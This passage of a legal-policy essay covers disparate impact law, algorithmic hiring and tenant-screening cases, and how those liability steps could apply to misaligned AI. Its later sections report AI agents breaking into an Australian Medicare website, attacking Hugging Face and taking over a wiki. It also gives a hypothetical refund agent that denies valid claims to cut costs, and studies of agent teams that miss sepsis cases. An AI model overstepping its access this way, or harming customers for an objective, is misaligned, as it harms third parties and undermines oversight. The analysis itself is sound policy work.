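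The opinion's practical force is limited for now. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* concludes that it binds only the EEOC, which asked for it, while the National Women's Law Center describes it as affecting the executive agencies that enforce such laws. Neither treats it as binding on courts. In March 2026, a federal judge in California rejected the office's interpretation of a different statute, which governs the CFPB's funding. Employers that abandon validation because of the opinion still risk liability.

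The opinion gives defendants a ready-made argument, though, and Crowell & Moring expects it in future cases (*DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026). The law professor Josh Blackman welcomed the opinion in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Office of Legal Counsel Concludes That Disparate Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) and described another route to the Supreme Court. The EEOC could sue a company for making race-conscious decisions to avoid disparate impact claims, and the company's defense would raise the constitutional question. A ruling for the government could also threaten state disparate impact laws, since the Equal Protection Clause applies to states.

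### The Montgomery County case

On October 19, 2026, the Supreme Court accepted a case about selective middle school programs in Montgomery County, Maryland. People may mistake it for the test Scalia predicted. In *Petition for Writ of Certiorari*, the parents' lawyers, Roper, Kieser and colleagues, allege that the county changed its neutral admissions criteria to reduce the number of Asian American students, who had made up nearly half of enrollment.

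The county now holds a lottery for students who score at or above the 85th percentile among students at schools with similar poverty levels. According to the parents, students at the lowest-poverty schools needed a math score at the 93rd percentile districtwide to enter the lottery for the science programs, while students at the highest-poverty schools needed a score at the 60th. Asian American students tend to go to the low-poverty schools.

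The federal appeals court that covers Maryland ruled against the parents without considering whether the county had a discriminatory purpose. Under that court's rule, a racial group has no claim unless its share of admissions falls below its share of applicants. If a group makes up 30% of applicants, a district could deliberately cut the group's share of places from 45% to 31% without facing an inquiry into motive. One other federal appeals court has a similar rule, and two have rejected it.

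In *Association for Education Fairness v. Montgomery County Board of Education* (2026), the Supreme Court will decide whether plaintiffs who challenge a neutral admissions policy must show "an aggregate disparate impact relative to its share of the applicant pool". The docket shows that the justices rewrote the question to ask this. The parents' brief is due on December 10 and the county's on January 19, 2027, so a decision will probably come by summer.

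The Court may well leave Title VII alone. The parents are suing a public school board under the Constitution, and they allege intent. They have to show disparate impact as well, whereas workers suing under Title VII rely on it because they can't prove intent. The Court could drop that extra requirement and send the case back without deciding what Congress may prohibit. The parents' lawyers tell the justices that the Court need not examine the evidence of intent.

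The reasoning could still affect how employers correct their software. In an earlier case about a selective school in Virginia, Justices Alito and Thomas argued that neutral criteria can be intentional discrimination if officials adopt them to change the racial balance. If a majority agreed, a similar argument could apply to a public employer that switched hiring models to narrow a racial gap. After the switch to the alternative model, group A makes up 60% of applicants and 63% of those selected. Its members would have no constitutional claim under the appeals court's rule, but they might have one if the Supreme Court rejects that rule.

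### Which corrections are lawful

Courts have said little about correcting algorithms, so developers have to rely mostly on *Ricci* and the text of Title VII. The table ranks an employer's main options by legal risk.

| Correction | Example | Risk of a disparate treatment claim |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the target or data before deployment | Replacing biased supervisor ratings with a record of completed work | Low, if the change has a reason unrelated to race |
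| Choosing among models with group outcomes in view | Picking the equally accurate model with the smaller gap | Moderate and disputed |
| Using a protected trait as an input | Letting the model see each applicant's race | High when it scores applicants; unsettled if only training uses the trait |
| Setting different thresholds | Selecting the top 26% of each group | Very high; Title VII expressly prohibits this for employment tests |

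A developer is safest when it fixes the target or the data before anyone relies on the system. The *Ricci* majority said that an employer may consider how to design a test "to provide a fair opportunity for all individuals, regardless of their race". The developer of the hospital algorithm had a good medical reason to stop predicting cost alone, whatever the racial effect. A company should record such a reason when it makes the change, because the Office of Legal Counsel considers even a neutral action discriminatory if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. Banks and colleagues warn that retraining a model on reweighted data to narrow a racial gap could fail under that approach.

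Choosing among finished models is harder to classify. Every applicant faces the same model and the same cutoff, and the model doesn't use race. Pauline Kim has argued that race-aware methods for removing bias need not involve racial classification. But Daniel Ho and Alice Xiang, whom Banks and colleagues cite, think courts will probably treat most such methods as a form of affirmative action.

Kim has the better argument when the models perform equally well. Title VII prohibits employers from refusing a less discriminatory alternative, and nobody can identify one without comparing group outcomes. In *Inclusive Communities*, the Supreme Court also said that "mere awareness of race" does not doom an effort to solve a problem with race-neutral tools. The Office of Legal Counsel's position, moreover, leaves employers with no obviously safe choice, because it treats refusing an equally effective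 alternative as evidence of discrimination but also treats acting to change the racial balance as discrimination.

A company can lower its risk by making the choice before deployment and by adopting a general rule, such as picking the model with the smallest gap between groups among those that predict equally well, whichever group that favors. The company takes a bigger risk if it gives up accuracy to narrow the gap.

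Giving the model a protected trait as an input is much riskier, because two applicants who are otherwise identical can then get different scores. Accuracy is not a defense. In *Manhart*, the Supreme Court ruled that an employer could not make women pay more into a pension plan than men, even though women live longer on average. The law is less clear if a developer uses the trait only in training, for instance to penalize a gap between groups, because the finished model applies one formula to everyone but the developer used the trait to choose that formula.

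Using separate thresholds to select the top 26% of each group would eliminate the gap in the hiring example. The employer would take 312 people from group A and 208 from group B. But some members of group A would be rejected in favor of members of group B with lower scores. Since 1991, Title VII has prohibited employers from adjusting scores or using different cutoffs on employment-related tests because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Even if a company successfully argued that a résumé score is not a "test", ordinary disparate treatment law would still be a serious obstacle.

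*Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI* reads *Ricci* as protecting people who have already relied on a process, which leaves room for changes that affect only future applicants. On that reading, a company that finds a disparity after a hiring round should usually fix the model for the next round and leave the completed one alone. To discard or rescore the results on racial grounds, it would need a strong basis in evidence that they were unlawful. The disparity in the hiring example would not be enough by itself, but proof that a model could not predict performance within either group might be.

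Companies can't assume that a correction is safe because the government once demanded it. In 2022, the Justice Department sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act over a system that disproportionately showed ads for homes in mostly Black zip codes to Black users and ads for homes in mostly white zip codes to white users. Meta settled by agreeing to add a second system that rebalances the audience for each ad. The department's current theory would make a similar correction hard to defend, although its June opinion concerned only Title VII.

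### A disparity without a motive

If disparate impact is only a way of detecting hidden motives, it doesn't cover a disparity that nobody wanted. The developer of an optimizing system can usually explain such a disparity as a by-product of minimizing prediction error. Under the Office of Legal Counsel's test, that explanation is legitimate, and the plaintiff would have to rule it out.

The postcode model would probably pass, because the employer has a rational interest in how long employees stay and never asked the model to use postcode as a proxy for group membership. Banks and colleagues call a test of discriminatory intent "unworkable, if not incoherent" for AI systems, partly because nobody can infer a developer's purpose from a model too complex to explain.

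Plaintiffs could still win if an employer refused an equally effective model with a smaller racial gap, because the refusal would give a court some reason to infer intent. Such models are often easier to find than alternatives to human judgment. The Court made a similar point in *Callais* when it noted that computers let plaintiffs easily find a better map if one exists. But the employer could reply that it refused because it did not want to choose a model by race. *Callais* also prohibits plaintiffs from using race as a criterion when they draw an alternative map. The office did not ask for an equivalent rule in employment cases, but if courts adopted one, plaintiffs could no longer search for a better model by penalizing the racial gap.

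The office's approach would also discourage companies from testing their systems, because a company that never measures a disparity is harder to accuse of intending it. After the opinion came out, employers were unsure whether to continue testing, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026). The former EEOC officials call disparate impact "one of the few legal guardrails" that make employers check automated systems for unjustified barriers.

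The office did not apply its theory to age claims, because the Constitution treats race, but not age, as a suspect classification. Under the theory, an older worker could therefore still challenge a hiring model for an unintended disparity, but a Black worker rejected by the same model would have to show that someone probably intended the racial disparity.

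## What enforcement has achieved

In the largest study of employment cases, employers won more than three-quarters of the time. This weakens the argument that disparate impact law pressures employers into race-based decisions, which depends on employers having good reason to fear losing. The main cases about automated systems have ended in settlements that changed how a few companies operate, but no court in those cases decided whether a model was justified.

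### How often plaintiffs win

Michael Selmi's *Was the Disparate Impact Theory a Mistake?* (2006) examines federal rulings on disparate impact claims in employment from selected years between 1983 and 2002. Selmi found the rulings by searching a legal database, and he included rulings that courts had not officially published. He left out cases that only mentioned the theory or dealt only with procedure.

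| Courts and years | Cases | Plaintiff succeeded | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals, 1984–85 | 49 | 14 | 29% |
| Appeals, 1994–95 | 30 | 3 | 10% |
| Appeals, 1999–2001 | 51 | 8 | 16% |
| Trial courts, 1983 | 25 | 12 | 48% |
| Trial courts, 1987 | 31 | 9 | 29% |
| Trial courts, 1991 | 35 | 10 | 29% |
| Trial courts, 1996 | 26 | 3 | 12% |
| Trial courts, 1999 | 24 | 5 | 21% |
| Trial courts, 2002 | 30 | 4 | 13% |

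Plaintiffs succeeded in 19.2% of the appeals and 25.1% of the trial court cases. These figures overstate how often plaintiffs won, because Selmi also counted it as a success when a trial judge let a claim continue or an appeals court sent a case back for further proceedings. Cases sent back account for 15 of the 25 successes on appeal. Without the claims that were only allowed to continue, plaintiffs won 26 of 154 trial court cases, or 16.9%. Other studies, using different data, had found success rates of about 35% for employment discrimination cases in general and about 50% for civil cases.

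In 21 of the 43 successful trial court cases, the plaintiff also succeeded on a claim of intentional discrimination. The other 22 plaintiffs, about 13% of the 171, needed disparate impact liability to get as far as they did.

Selmi attributes much of the decline to changes in cases about employment tests. In the 1970s, plaintiffs often beat employers that, like Duke Power, had made little or no effort to validate a test. Employers then began to validate their tests, and courts became more willing to accept the validation studies. The Justice Department and civil rights groups, which had brought many of the early cases, also brought fewer. From 1991, lawyers also had a reason to plead intent wherever they could, because plaintiffs could recover damages for intentional discrimination but not for disparate impact.

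Housing plaintiffs have done no better. Seicshnaydre (2013) reviewed forty years of appeals under the Fair Housing Act and found that plaintiffs had a positive outcome in only 20% of disparate impact claims. Appeals courts upheld 33.3% of rulings for plaintiffs but 83.8% of rulings for defendants. Rigel Oliveri, a law professor who considers disparate impact theory vital in principle, calls it "a failure for fair housing advocates" in *Beyond Disparate Impact* because it is complicated, rarely used and seldom successful.

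Two interest groups disagree about how plaintiffs have fared since the Supreme Court demanded "robust" causality in *Inclusive Communities*. The National Apartment Association, which represents landlords, reports that courts dismissed nearly all the claims it reviewed, usually for failing that requirement. The National Fair Housing Alliance (2018) found that plaintiffs consistently met it in "heartland" cases, the Court's term for suits such as challenges to zoning rules that exclude certain people. Both could be right, since the Alliance looked at a narrower set of cases. In *Pleading for Housing Justice*, Morris-Sammons (2025) argues that the requirement makes courts ignore the history of segregation behind a disparity. A suit over tenant-screening software falls outside the heartland as the Court described it, so the landlords' count is probably the better guide to its chances.

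### What the counts leave out

Win rates describe only the claims that judges decided. Suppose 100 workers bring claims, employers settle the 40 strongest, and plaintiffs win 12 of the remaining 60. The reported win rate would be 20%, although 52 of the 100 workers settled or won. Selmi cites an older estimate that only about a quarter of cases led to a published opinion, though databases now cover more.

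Selmi concedes that employers may have quietly settled many cases about tests, where the law was clearest. For other practices, he thinks the win rate is too low for employers to have settled many strong claims early. This argument is weak because the win rate would also be low if the strong claims had settled. His better argument is that most successful disparate impact cases are high-stakes class actions, which tend to produce at least one ruling before they settle.

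Weak claims, by contrast, lower the measured success rate. Many plaintiffs add a disparate impact claim to a lawsuit about intentional discrimination and never develop it. Selmi found that these claims never succeed, and that the overall rate would rise significantly without them. He kept them in his count because studies of other kinds of lawsuit also include hopeless claims. He also found that success was rare even among properly argued claims.

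### SafeRent, Earnest and Meta

SafeRent Solutions sells landlords a score that predicts how good a tenant an applicant will be. Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts with a publicly funded housing voucher, lost an apartment because of her score. She and other applicants sued in 2022. According to Cohen Milstein, a law firm that represented them, the score did not account for vouchers, although housing authorities pay on average more than 73% of a voucher holder's rent directly to the landlord. The plaintiffs argued that this omission had a disparate impact on Black and Hispanic applicants. The U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts (2024) approved a settlement that also covers a class of people with claims based on income.

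SafeRent argued that it only supplied scores and that landlords made the decisions, much as Workday later argued. The judge let the claims against it continue, according to ABC News' *Class action lawsuit on AI-related discrimination reaches final settlement*. SafeRent then agreed to pay $2.275 million without admitting fault. For five years, it must omit scores and recommendations based on them from its reports on voucher holders. Bloomberg Law's *SafeRent's $2.3 Million Deal in AI Screening Tool Suit Approved* (2024) reports that landlords who request a score must certify that the applicant has no voucher.

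This remedy exempts voucher holders from the model's scoring but does not change the model. Black applicants without vouchers still get scores, and nobody had to show whether those scores predict anything. But because the remedy distinguishes applicants by voucher status rather than race, it carries little of the legal risk that came with correcting models by group.

Massachusetts's attorney general, Andrea Campbell, reached a settlement with Earnest Operations, a student loan company that used AI models to decide who could borrow and on what terms. Her office alleged, among other things, that the model for one product used the "Cohort Default Rate", the average rate at which borrowers from a given school fail to repay, and that this made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than white applicants to be turned down or offered worse terms (*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement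 With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). Like the postcode model, it judged people partly by the record of others around them.

Most of the case concerned effects, but Earnest also had a "Knockout Rule" that automatically rejected some applicants because of their immigration status. Because that rule was explicit, no statistics were needed to prove it. The company agreed to pay the state $2.5 million, drop both the variable and the rule, adopt written policies for its use of AI, and report regularly on its compliance.

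The attorney general went further than a typical disparate impact claim by alleging that Earnest's failure to test its models for disparate impact was itself unfair. National Law Review reports that the case rested on the state's consumer protection law as well as the federal credit statute. The state could therefore pursue a similar case even if courts accept the CFPB's new view that the federal statute doesn't cover disparate impact.

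The Justice Department sued Meta in 2022, in its first case about algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act, and settled the same day. It alleged that Meta engaged in disparate treatment by designing advertising algorithms that used race, sex and other protected traits, and that the algorithms had a disparate impact because they affected groups differently. Meta paid $115,054, the maximum penalty under the Act and a trivial sum for a company of its size. For housing ads, it also stopped using "Special Ad Audience", a tool that found users who resembled an advertiser's existing audience.

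The rebalancing system that Meta agreed to add was far more demanding than the penalty. It had to narrow the demographic gap between the people an advertiser's settings allowed to see a housing ad and the people who saw it. In January 2023, Meta and the Justice Department agreed on targets covering most housing ads. By the end of that year, the gap had to be no more than 10% by sex for 91.7% of those ads and by estimated race or ethnicity for 81.0% of them. An outside firm, Guidehouse, checked the results, and the court's oversight was to last until June 27, 2026. This is the only one of the three settlements with numerical targets for the system's effects, although they measure only who sees an ad and don't track who gets a home.

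Lawyers often cite a fourth settlement, between the EEOC and the tutoring company iTutorGroup, as an early win against biased AI. The EEOC alleged that the company had programmed its application software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. iTutorGroup paid $365,000 in 2023. The alleged conduct was disparate treatment, meaning intentional discrimination, so the settlement is not evidence about liability for unintended effects.

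None of the three settlements over discriminatory effects required a court to rule on business necessity or a less discriminatory alternative. *Mobley v. Workday* may eventually require such a ruling, but has not yet. Settlements with federal agencies can also be short-lived. In 2026, the FTC agreed to relax the obligations of two car dealers.

### Whether companies changed their conduct

The best evidence of deterrence concerns employment tests. If Selmi is right that plaintiffs began to lose testing cases because employers had validated their tests, some of the fall in win rates is a sign that the doctrine worked. But he inferred this from court opinions and did not survey employers, and his data exclude employers that were never sued.

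Hiring vendors tend to adjust their models to satisfy the four-fifths rule, which suggests that the law has some deterrent effect on the use of algorithms too, although that rule is only a rule of thumb. There is less evidence that the law deters lenders. The search for alternatives to Upstart's model followed outside pressure, so it doesn't show what lenders normally do. If the allegations against Earnest are true, the lender was still using untested models about fifty years after Congress passed the credit statute.

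A company can also change its practice without changing the result. Bayonne, New Jersey, dropped a residency requirement for city jobs after the NAACP sued over its effects. The number of minority employees then fell, probably because of a statewide civil service exam, and a federal appeals court let the city bring the requirement back.

### New York City's audit law

New York City tried to make employers measure disparities before anyone sued. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) explains that Local Law 144 prohibits employers from using certain automated hiring and promotion tools unless the tool has had a bias audit and the employer has given the required notices. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023. Employers must publish a summary showing how often the tool selects people of each race and sex, or scores them above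 the median, and the ratio between groups. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can comply with it even if the published results show a large disparity.

Few employers have published audit reports or notices to applicants. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had student investigators check the websites of 391 employers, and they found audit reports from 18 and notices from 13. This does not prove that the other employers broke the law, because each employer decides for itself whether the law applies. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, the law covers a tool only if the tool's output is the sole factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor, or overrides conclusions reached by other means. An employer can therefore say that its recruiters give other factors more weight, and outsiders cannot check.

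Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published up to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although, according to an industry report, more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8, always when comparing groups by race or by race and sex combined. In the smaller set of reports that Wright and colleagues had collected, 96% of the individual ratios were above 0.8. These findings are compatible because each report in the smaller set contained about 30 ratios, and if every ratio had a 4% chance of being below 0.8, about 70% of such reports would include at least one that was.

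The audits are poor evidence either way. According to Gerchick and colleagues, 83% lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and several lacked it for most. They calculated that 70% of the ratios could fall below 0.8 if all of these applicants belonged to the group in question, and that 28% still could if they resembled the rest of the applicants. The law also lets auditors combine data from several employers, so a company can publish an audit that includes none of its own applicants. Some auditors used invented data, and one set of test scores came from a random number generator.

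New York City did little to enforce its AI hiring law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarizes a review by the New York State Comptroller, who called enforcement "ineffective". The city had examined 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17. The city's complaint line misdirected three-quarters of the auditors' test calls. Some of the missing audits therefore probably reflect violations.

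Enforcement in New York City may improve. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the city's consumer agency has a larger budget, a new data analysis division and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the FTC. The law firm advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use.

### Little harm, hidden harm or a hard test

Courts may have issued few judgments against automated systems because the systems do little harm, because nobody detects the harm, or because plaintiffs can't meet the legal test. Low win rates are evidence only for the third explanation, since they cover only people who found a disparity and sued over it. That evidence is fairly strong for conventional practices. Plaintiffs succeeded around 20% of the time in two separate counts, one in employment and one in housing. Bloomberg Government's *Disparate Impact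 Liability Targeted Anew in DEI Legal Battle* quotes legal scholars who call the three-step test and its statistics significant hurdles. But some of those plaintiffs lost because the employer had a good employment test, and Congress intended such employers to win.

There are too few rulings on automated systems to calculate a win rate, but judging by the cases that succeeded, the main obstacle seems to be detecting the harm. Federal housing officials investigated Meta before the Justice Department sued, and the Massachusetts attorney general investigated Earnest. Both agencies could demand information that a rejected applicant never sees. The *SafeRent* plaintiffs lacked that power, but they knew they had been denied an apartment because of a score, and they could identify an obvious factor that the score left out. The *Mobley* plaintiffs have struggled to get data even after identifying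 the vendor and its tools.

The argument that these systems do little harm rests mainly on the résumé experiments, which usually found small gaps but can't detect disparities that come from proxies. Many products may be harmless, but the hospital algorithm was not, and its disparity became public only when researchers obtained patients' records. The small number of lawsuits doesn't show that other systems are fair, because nobody outside the companies may have examined them.

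New York City's law could have helped distinguish between these explanations. If the main problem is that harm stays hidden, published audits should lead to more claims, because rejected applicants would know which tools to challenge. But there are so few audits, and so much data is missing, that this prediction has barely been tested.

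## Applying the same steps to misaligned AI

Disparate impact law covers only differences between protected groups, so no one can use it to sue over misaligned AI in general. A legislature could create a similar claim for other harms, with the same steps. An invented case about refunds and a real case about a hacked government website show where those steps would work and where they would fail.

### A refund agent and a breached portal

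A retailer puts an AI agent in charge of refund requests and tells it to reduce refund costs. Customers make 50,000 valid claims a year. The retailer's staff used to deny 2,000 of these (4%) by mistake. The agent denies 4,500 (9%), so 2,500 more customers go without money the retailer owes them. Nobody told the agent to deny valid claims, but doing so lowers refund costs just as much as denying fraudulent ones.

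In the real case, on June 19, 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a public Australian website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament. The agent was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency, then turned to the Medicare site and retrieved both public and non-public files. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

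Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach in September. According to *Press conference* (Prime Minister of Australia, 2026), the site holds non-sensitive statistics, and investigators did not believe that the agent had accessed personal information. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records (Compton, *Australian prime minister says OpenAI agent accessed government health website*, 2026). Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor" but said the breach was unacceptable (Xinhua, *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable*, 2026). A government taskforce is examining whether the breach was illegal and whether current law is adequate.

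### Which practice to challenge

A claimant could challenge the model, the instruction or the deployment (the tools, permissions and checks around the model). The best choice is something the defendant controls and could change to reduce the harm.

In the refund case, an investigator can find out what caused the increase in wrongful denials by rerunning the agent on old claims. Suppose the rate falls to 4% when the same model is told to pay every valid claim, and also when a rival model gets the original instruction. The increase then required both this model and this instruction, so neither the developer nor the retailer can put all the blame on the other.

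In *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) doubt that anyone can separate human and machine contributions in this way, arguing that modern agents are too unpredictable and too responsive to their users. They would replace the search for causes with strict or no-fault liability for enterprises. They may be right about a single decision, but repeated runs over thousands of refund claims can show how much each component adds on average.

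That method would be much less useful for the Medicare breach, because the agent's path depended on what it found on live websites. The instruction to research medical spending was harmless. OpenAI built and ran the agent, so there is no dispute between a developer and a deployer. The most plausible practice to challenge is letting internal agents reach outside websites without the usual safeguards.

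A later incident suggests a narrower practice that a claimant could challenge. In July, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Fortune's (2026) summary of OpenAI's technical report, the agents behaved worst when they had a task that might be impossible and a great deal of time and computing power to spend on it. A claimant who challenged that combination would need OpenAI's records to show that it also contributed to the Medicare breach.

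### What to compare the effect with

No applicant is entitled to a job, so in a disparate impact case the comparison between groups is what reveals the wrong. The refund agent may treat every group equally badly. A claimant can still measure its effect against a baseline:

excess harm = *n* × (*p*₁ − *p*₀)

Here *n* is the number of valid claims, *p*₁ is the agent's rate of wrongful denials and *p*₀ is the baseline rate. The result depends heavily on the baseline, as these invented figures show:

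| Baseline | Wrongful denials | Excess harm from the agent |
|---|---|---|
| The retailer's own staff | 4% | 2,500 |
| A typical competitor | 6% | 1,500 |
| The agent with a person checking its denials | 3% | 3,000 |
| No mistakes at all | 0% | 4,500 |

Each baseline has a drawback. The retailer's own record is the easiest to measure, but it favors companies that used to be careless. If the staff had wrongly denied 12% of valid claims, the agent would look like an improvement. A comparison with competitors would excuse a whole industry that adopted the same bad agent. A baseline of no mistakes would make every company liable at this step, since any process that stops fraud will deny some valid claims. The retailer's record is probably the best starting point, because the claimant can argue later that a better system was possible.

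Statistical tests carry over easily. With 50,000 valid claims before the change and 50,000 after, the rise in denials from 4% to 9% has a z-score of about 32, so chance can't explain it. The four-fifths rule would miss it, because approvals of valid claims fell only from 96% to 91%, a ratio of 0.95. The retailer might reply that the claims had changed, for example because it started selling products with more complicated warranties. The retailer could test this by having its staff keep handling a random tenth of claims, but a customer couldn't run that test.

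Proving the effect on a particular customer is harder. If the agent also denied every claim that staff would have denied, 2,500 of its 4,500 wrongful denials were due to the change. A customer picked at random from the 4,500 then has a 56% chance of having lost money because of the change, just above the 50% that civil courts usually require. If the agent's wrongful denial rate had been 7%, the chance would have been 43%, and no customer could have proved from these figures alone that the change caused their loss. A claim based on the practice's total effect avoids this problem. Any of the 4,500 could sue for the refund under their contract, but few people will sue over one purchase.

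A court would need no comparison group for the Medicare breach, because outsiders are not supposed to enter non-public files at all. The size of the breach is harder to establish. Marles said the system had not been compromised in any way, but OpenAI said in its notice that its model had read parts of internal program files and created a small test file on the server. Both accounts suggest limited damage, but neither includes a number that a court could weigh against the benefits of OpenAI's research.

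### What benefit excuses the harm

The retailer would defend its agent by pointing to the savings. Suppose that customers also make 10,000 invalid claims a year and that the average refund is $80:

| | Staff | Agent | Agent with a person checking its denials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid claims denied | 2,000 | 4,500 | 1,500 |
| Invalid claims paid | 3,000 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Total refunds | $4.08 million | $3.72 million | $3.98 million |

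The agent lowers refunds by $360,000, but the retailer owes customers $200,000 of that, so only the $160,000 from stopping invalid claims is a legitimate benefit. A court that asked only whether the agent achieved its objective would uphold it, just as a court that asked only how well the hospital algorithm predicted costs would have upheld that algorithm. A court should instead ask whether the agent can tell valid claims from invalid ones. Of the agent's 13,500 denials, 33% are wrong, compared with 22% of the 9,000 denials by staff.

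Employment law limits what counts as a justification by requiring a practice to be related to the job. A general rule for AI harms would have no equivalent limit, so a court would need some other way to decide how much harm a benefit can excuse. Compared with the staff, the agent wrongly denies five additional valid claims for every four additional invalid claims it stops. Most people would probably reject that trade, but disparate impact law does not establish what trade would be acceptable.

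For the Medicare breach, OpenAI's defense depends on how broadly the court defines the practice. No business need would excuse an employee who broke into a government website, so if the practice is the break-in, OpenAI loses. If the practice is running internal agents with fewer safeguards, OpenAI has a much better defense. Developers need to find out what their models can do before releasing them, and this breach did little damage. But the people who bear the risk of such testing have not agreed to it, and a similar agent could do far more damage elsewhere.

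### Whether a safer alternative exists

The retailer could have a person check every claim the agent denies. At $4 a check, 13,500 checks would cost $54,000, and the checkers would let another $16,000 of invalid claims through. The total of $70,000 would prevent 3,000 wrongful denials, at about $23 for each $80 refund. The retailer would still be $50,000 better off than with its staff, even though it would pay more customers what it owed them.

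This alternative, though, raises total refunds by $256,000, so it looks worse by the agent's original objective. If the law required an alternative to be equally effective at reducing refunds, the claimant would lose. The court has to reject that objective before it can compare the systems fairly.

Correcting the agent is legally simpler than correcting a hiring model. Nobody has to look at customers' race or sex to reduce wrongful denials, so the correction doesn't create a risk of disparate treatment, and the constitutional objection to disparate impact law doesn't apply.

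In the Medicare case, OpenAI already had at least one possible safer alternative, since its public models ran with safeguards that the internal agent lacked. OpenAI could reply that it needs to test models without those safeguards. That argument is reasonable for tests in a closed environment with copies of websites, but weaker for tests on the live internet. A claimant would still have to show that OpenAI could learn nearly as much from the closed environment.

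Under Title VII, the plaintiff must also show that the employer "refuses" to adopt the alternative. A retailer that learns about the checks and declines to add them has refused. Whether OpenAI had refused in June would depend on what it already knew about the risk, and outsiders could hardly have proposed an alternative to an internal experiment they didn't know about.

A court might conclude that the safest option is not to deploy the system at all. This conclusion fits better under the defendant's justification than under the search for an alternative, because a system that is never used doesn't serve the same purpose. If the retailer can't justify its agent, it has to stop using it, whether or not a better one exists.

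### Frequent, rare and undetected harms

The method works for refunds because the same decision happens thousands of times and someone can check the results. An independent auditor could recheck 400 random denials and would probably find about 33% of them wrong, give or take 5 percentage points. That is precise enough for a court to order a change, and the auditor could then take another sample. The retailer could also pay the customers it wrongly refused.

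Rare harms don't produce useful rates. If a developer tests an agent *n* times without a serious incident, the highest incident rate that is still consistent with this result at 95% confidence is the *p* that solves:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 10,000 tests without an incident, the true incident rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. If users ran the agent a million times a day, that could mean 300 incidents a day. The calculation also assumes that testing resembles real use. A company could therefore show an excellent safety record without ruling out an unacceptable risk, and a claimant could not show from one incident that the rate had risen.

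If the harm is also irreversible, a court can't rely on trying an alternative and measuring again. An order to stop a practice helps customers who seek refunds later, but it can't help someone who has died. Because this liability depends on effects, it offers no claim against an agent with a small chance of causing a disaster until the disaster happens.

Undetected harms are a problem even when they are common. OpenAI's security team reviewed "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" and had recorded the Medicare breach by August 12, almost two months after it happened. The agency that runs the site had apparently not detected the breach itself. On September 10, OpenAI emailed the agency, which didn't notice the email until the next day. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports that the prime minister complained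 that disclosure took too long.

In another incident, a swarm of OpenAI agents took over a German wiki. Fortune (2026) reports that the company confirmed this only after Reuters published the story, although unnamed employees said they had known for weeks. OpenAI then acknowledged that it needed to disclose more and said that the industry had no clear standard for reporting misalignment (Citizen Digital, *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*). Without a duty to report such incidents, exercising a right to sue over them would depend largely on leaks and voluntary disclosure by companies.

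### Harms among several agents

A company can also divide a task among several agents, and the team may cause harm even if no single agent is clearly at fault. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model, and repeated the comparison with five Anthropic models.

One task was to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents' goals were to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000, and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of cases would cost at least $1,445 per patient on average. The agents therefore had to exceed the cost limit or miss more than 5% of cases, much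 as the refund agent traded money against wrongful denials.

The teams made worse choices than the single agents. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's software caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agent's, missing 16 or 17 more of the 28 patients. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17, so a good result on one task is weak evidence of a good result on another.

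Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams concentrated on their own part of the software, tested the whole system less often, and were less likely to try to fix the problems they found. Accounting for these behaviors reduced the average gap from 24 points to 4. The explanation worked less well for the news task. The researchers also used another Claude model to label the behaviors, and they did not test other companies' models.

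This kind of harm fits the steps of a disparate impact claim surprisingly well. The practice is how the company organized its agents, and the single agent provides the missing comparison. The study also identified an alternative, in which the manager writes a safety document and makes one agent responsible for the whole system's safety. Teams organized this way did about as well as single agents on the sepsis task. Group chats and mutual review, which a company might cite as evidence of care, did not reliably help.

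Responsibility is less clear if the agents work for different people. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent serving everyone with teams in which each user had a separate agent. It used 77 scenarios in four simulated settings: a shared computing budget, a fully booked clinic, a queue for merging software changes, and group orders and bookings. The teams did worse overall in all four settings. On the computing budget, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message each other achieved 30% of the best possible result, compared with 64% for the single agent.

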